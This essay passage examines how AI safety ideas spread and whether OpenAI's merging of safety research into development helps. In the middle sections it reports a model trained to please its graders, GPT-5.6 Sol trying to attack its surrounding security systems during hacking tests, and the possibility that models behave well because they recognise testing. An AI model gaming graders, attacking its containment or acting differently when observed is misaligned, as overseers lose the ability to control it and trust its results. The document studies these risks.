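Two of the cases count against the explanation as a general rule. The Preparedness Framework has lasted for three years, although nobody outside OpenAI can run its tests on an unreleased model. Debate and iterated amplification have been public since 2018, yet six years later they had not entered products. Ideas that people are free to use will still go unused if they aren't ready, or if those who could use them have no reason to.

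Pausing is harder to classify. The idea that a company should set out in advance which abilities need stronger protection has spread widely, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits a METR proposal. Any company can copy such a rule, but it can pause only its own training. In August 2026, six months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Nobody would have predicted this from the fate of either company's safety team.

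The explanation seems to work for methods that do something their new users want. A procedure such as testing each model before release, like the work of Google's responsibility team, depends on the company's managers or on a law that binds them.

Outside access also affects how quickly weak ideas fail. Korznikov's group and the pseudonymous critic of Goodfire could test claims about features and neurons because the methods and suitable models were public. Nobody outside OpenAI could test a Preparedness assessment of Astra in the same way. A poor internal procedure might therefore last longer than a poor method that outsiders can try.

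### The case for merging safety work into development

OpenAI defends its reorganizations by saying that safety research belongs with the rest of its research, much as it did when it dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told Wired in July 2026 that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" because it was training models faster and releasing them more often.

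There is a good technical reason for this. A separate team that receives a finished model can object to it or add a filter, but many faults begin in training. Højmark and colleagues found that training had made a version of o3 more inclined to please its graders, and a filter would not undo that. OpenAI wrote in August that it was applying its alignment methods at more stages of training. It was changing reward models to detect unsafe behaviour, training models to be honest about what they had done, and discouraging them from exploiting faulty graders. Only people who work on training can make these changes. Learning from human preferences, the most widely used idea of the five, succeeded as part of training.

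OpenAI's results for Astra seem to support this. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

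The merger can't explain much of the improvement, though, because OpenAI published these figures less than two months after it and attributed the improvement to "several long-running alignment workstreams". OpenAI also designed the tests, and a model may behave well because it has recognized that it is being tested.

The drawback is that the person responsible for safety reports to someone who is also responsible for research. When Heidecke left, OpenAI put Jain under Glaese, who oversees both. Glaese may weigh the two fairly, but if a safety test threatens to delay a training run, she will hear the disagreement before anyone whose only concern is safety does. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

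The lab accepted those delays under the merged structure, which counts in its favour. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. But the delays came just after a public break-in, when carrying on as before would have been hard to defend, so they are weaker evidence than a delay over a private test result would be.

The merger probably took away less formal power than critics suggest. Since at least April 2025, the framework had let OpenAI's leaders reject the advisory group's recommendations, so the Preparedness team never had a veto. A separate team could, however, collect the evidence on every danger and present it without first agreeing on it with the people whose model was at stake.

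Google's responsibility staff had the opposite complaint when the company moved them away from the Gemini developers. Both objections are reasonable, and a company could address them by seating its testers with the developers but having the testers report to someone else.

OpenAI has started to bring in outsiders as well. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing findings. The assessors don't report to Glaese, so they could supply some of the independence that the merger removed. But the arrangement is a pilot, and OpenAI decides whether it continues.
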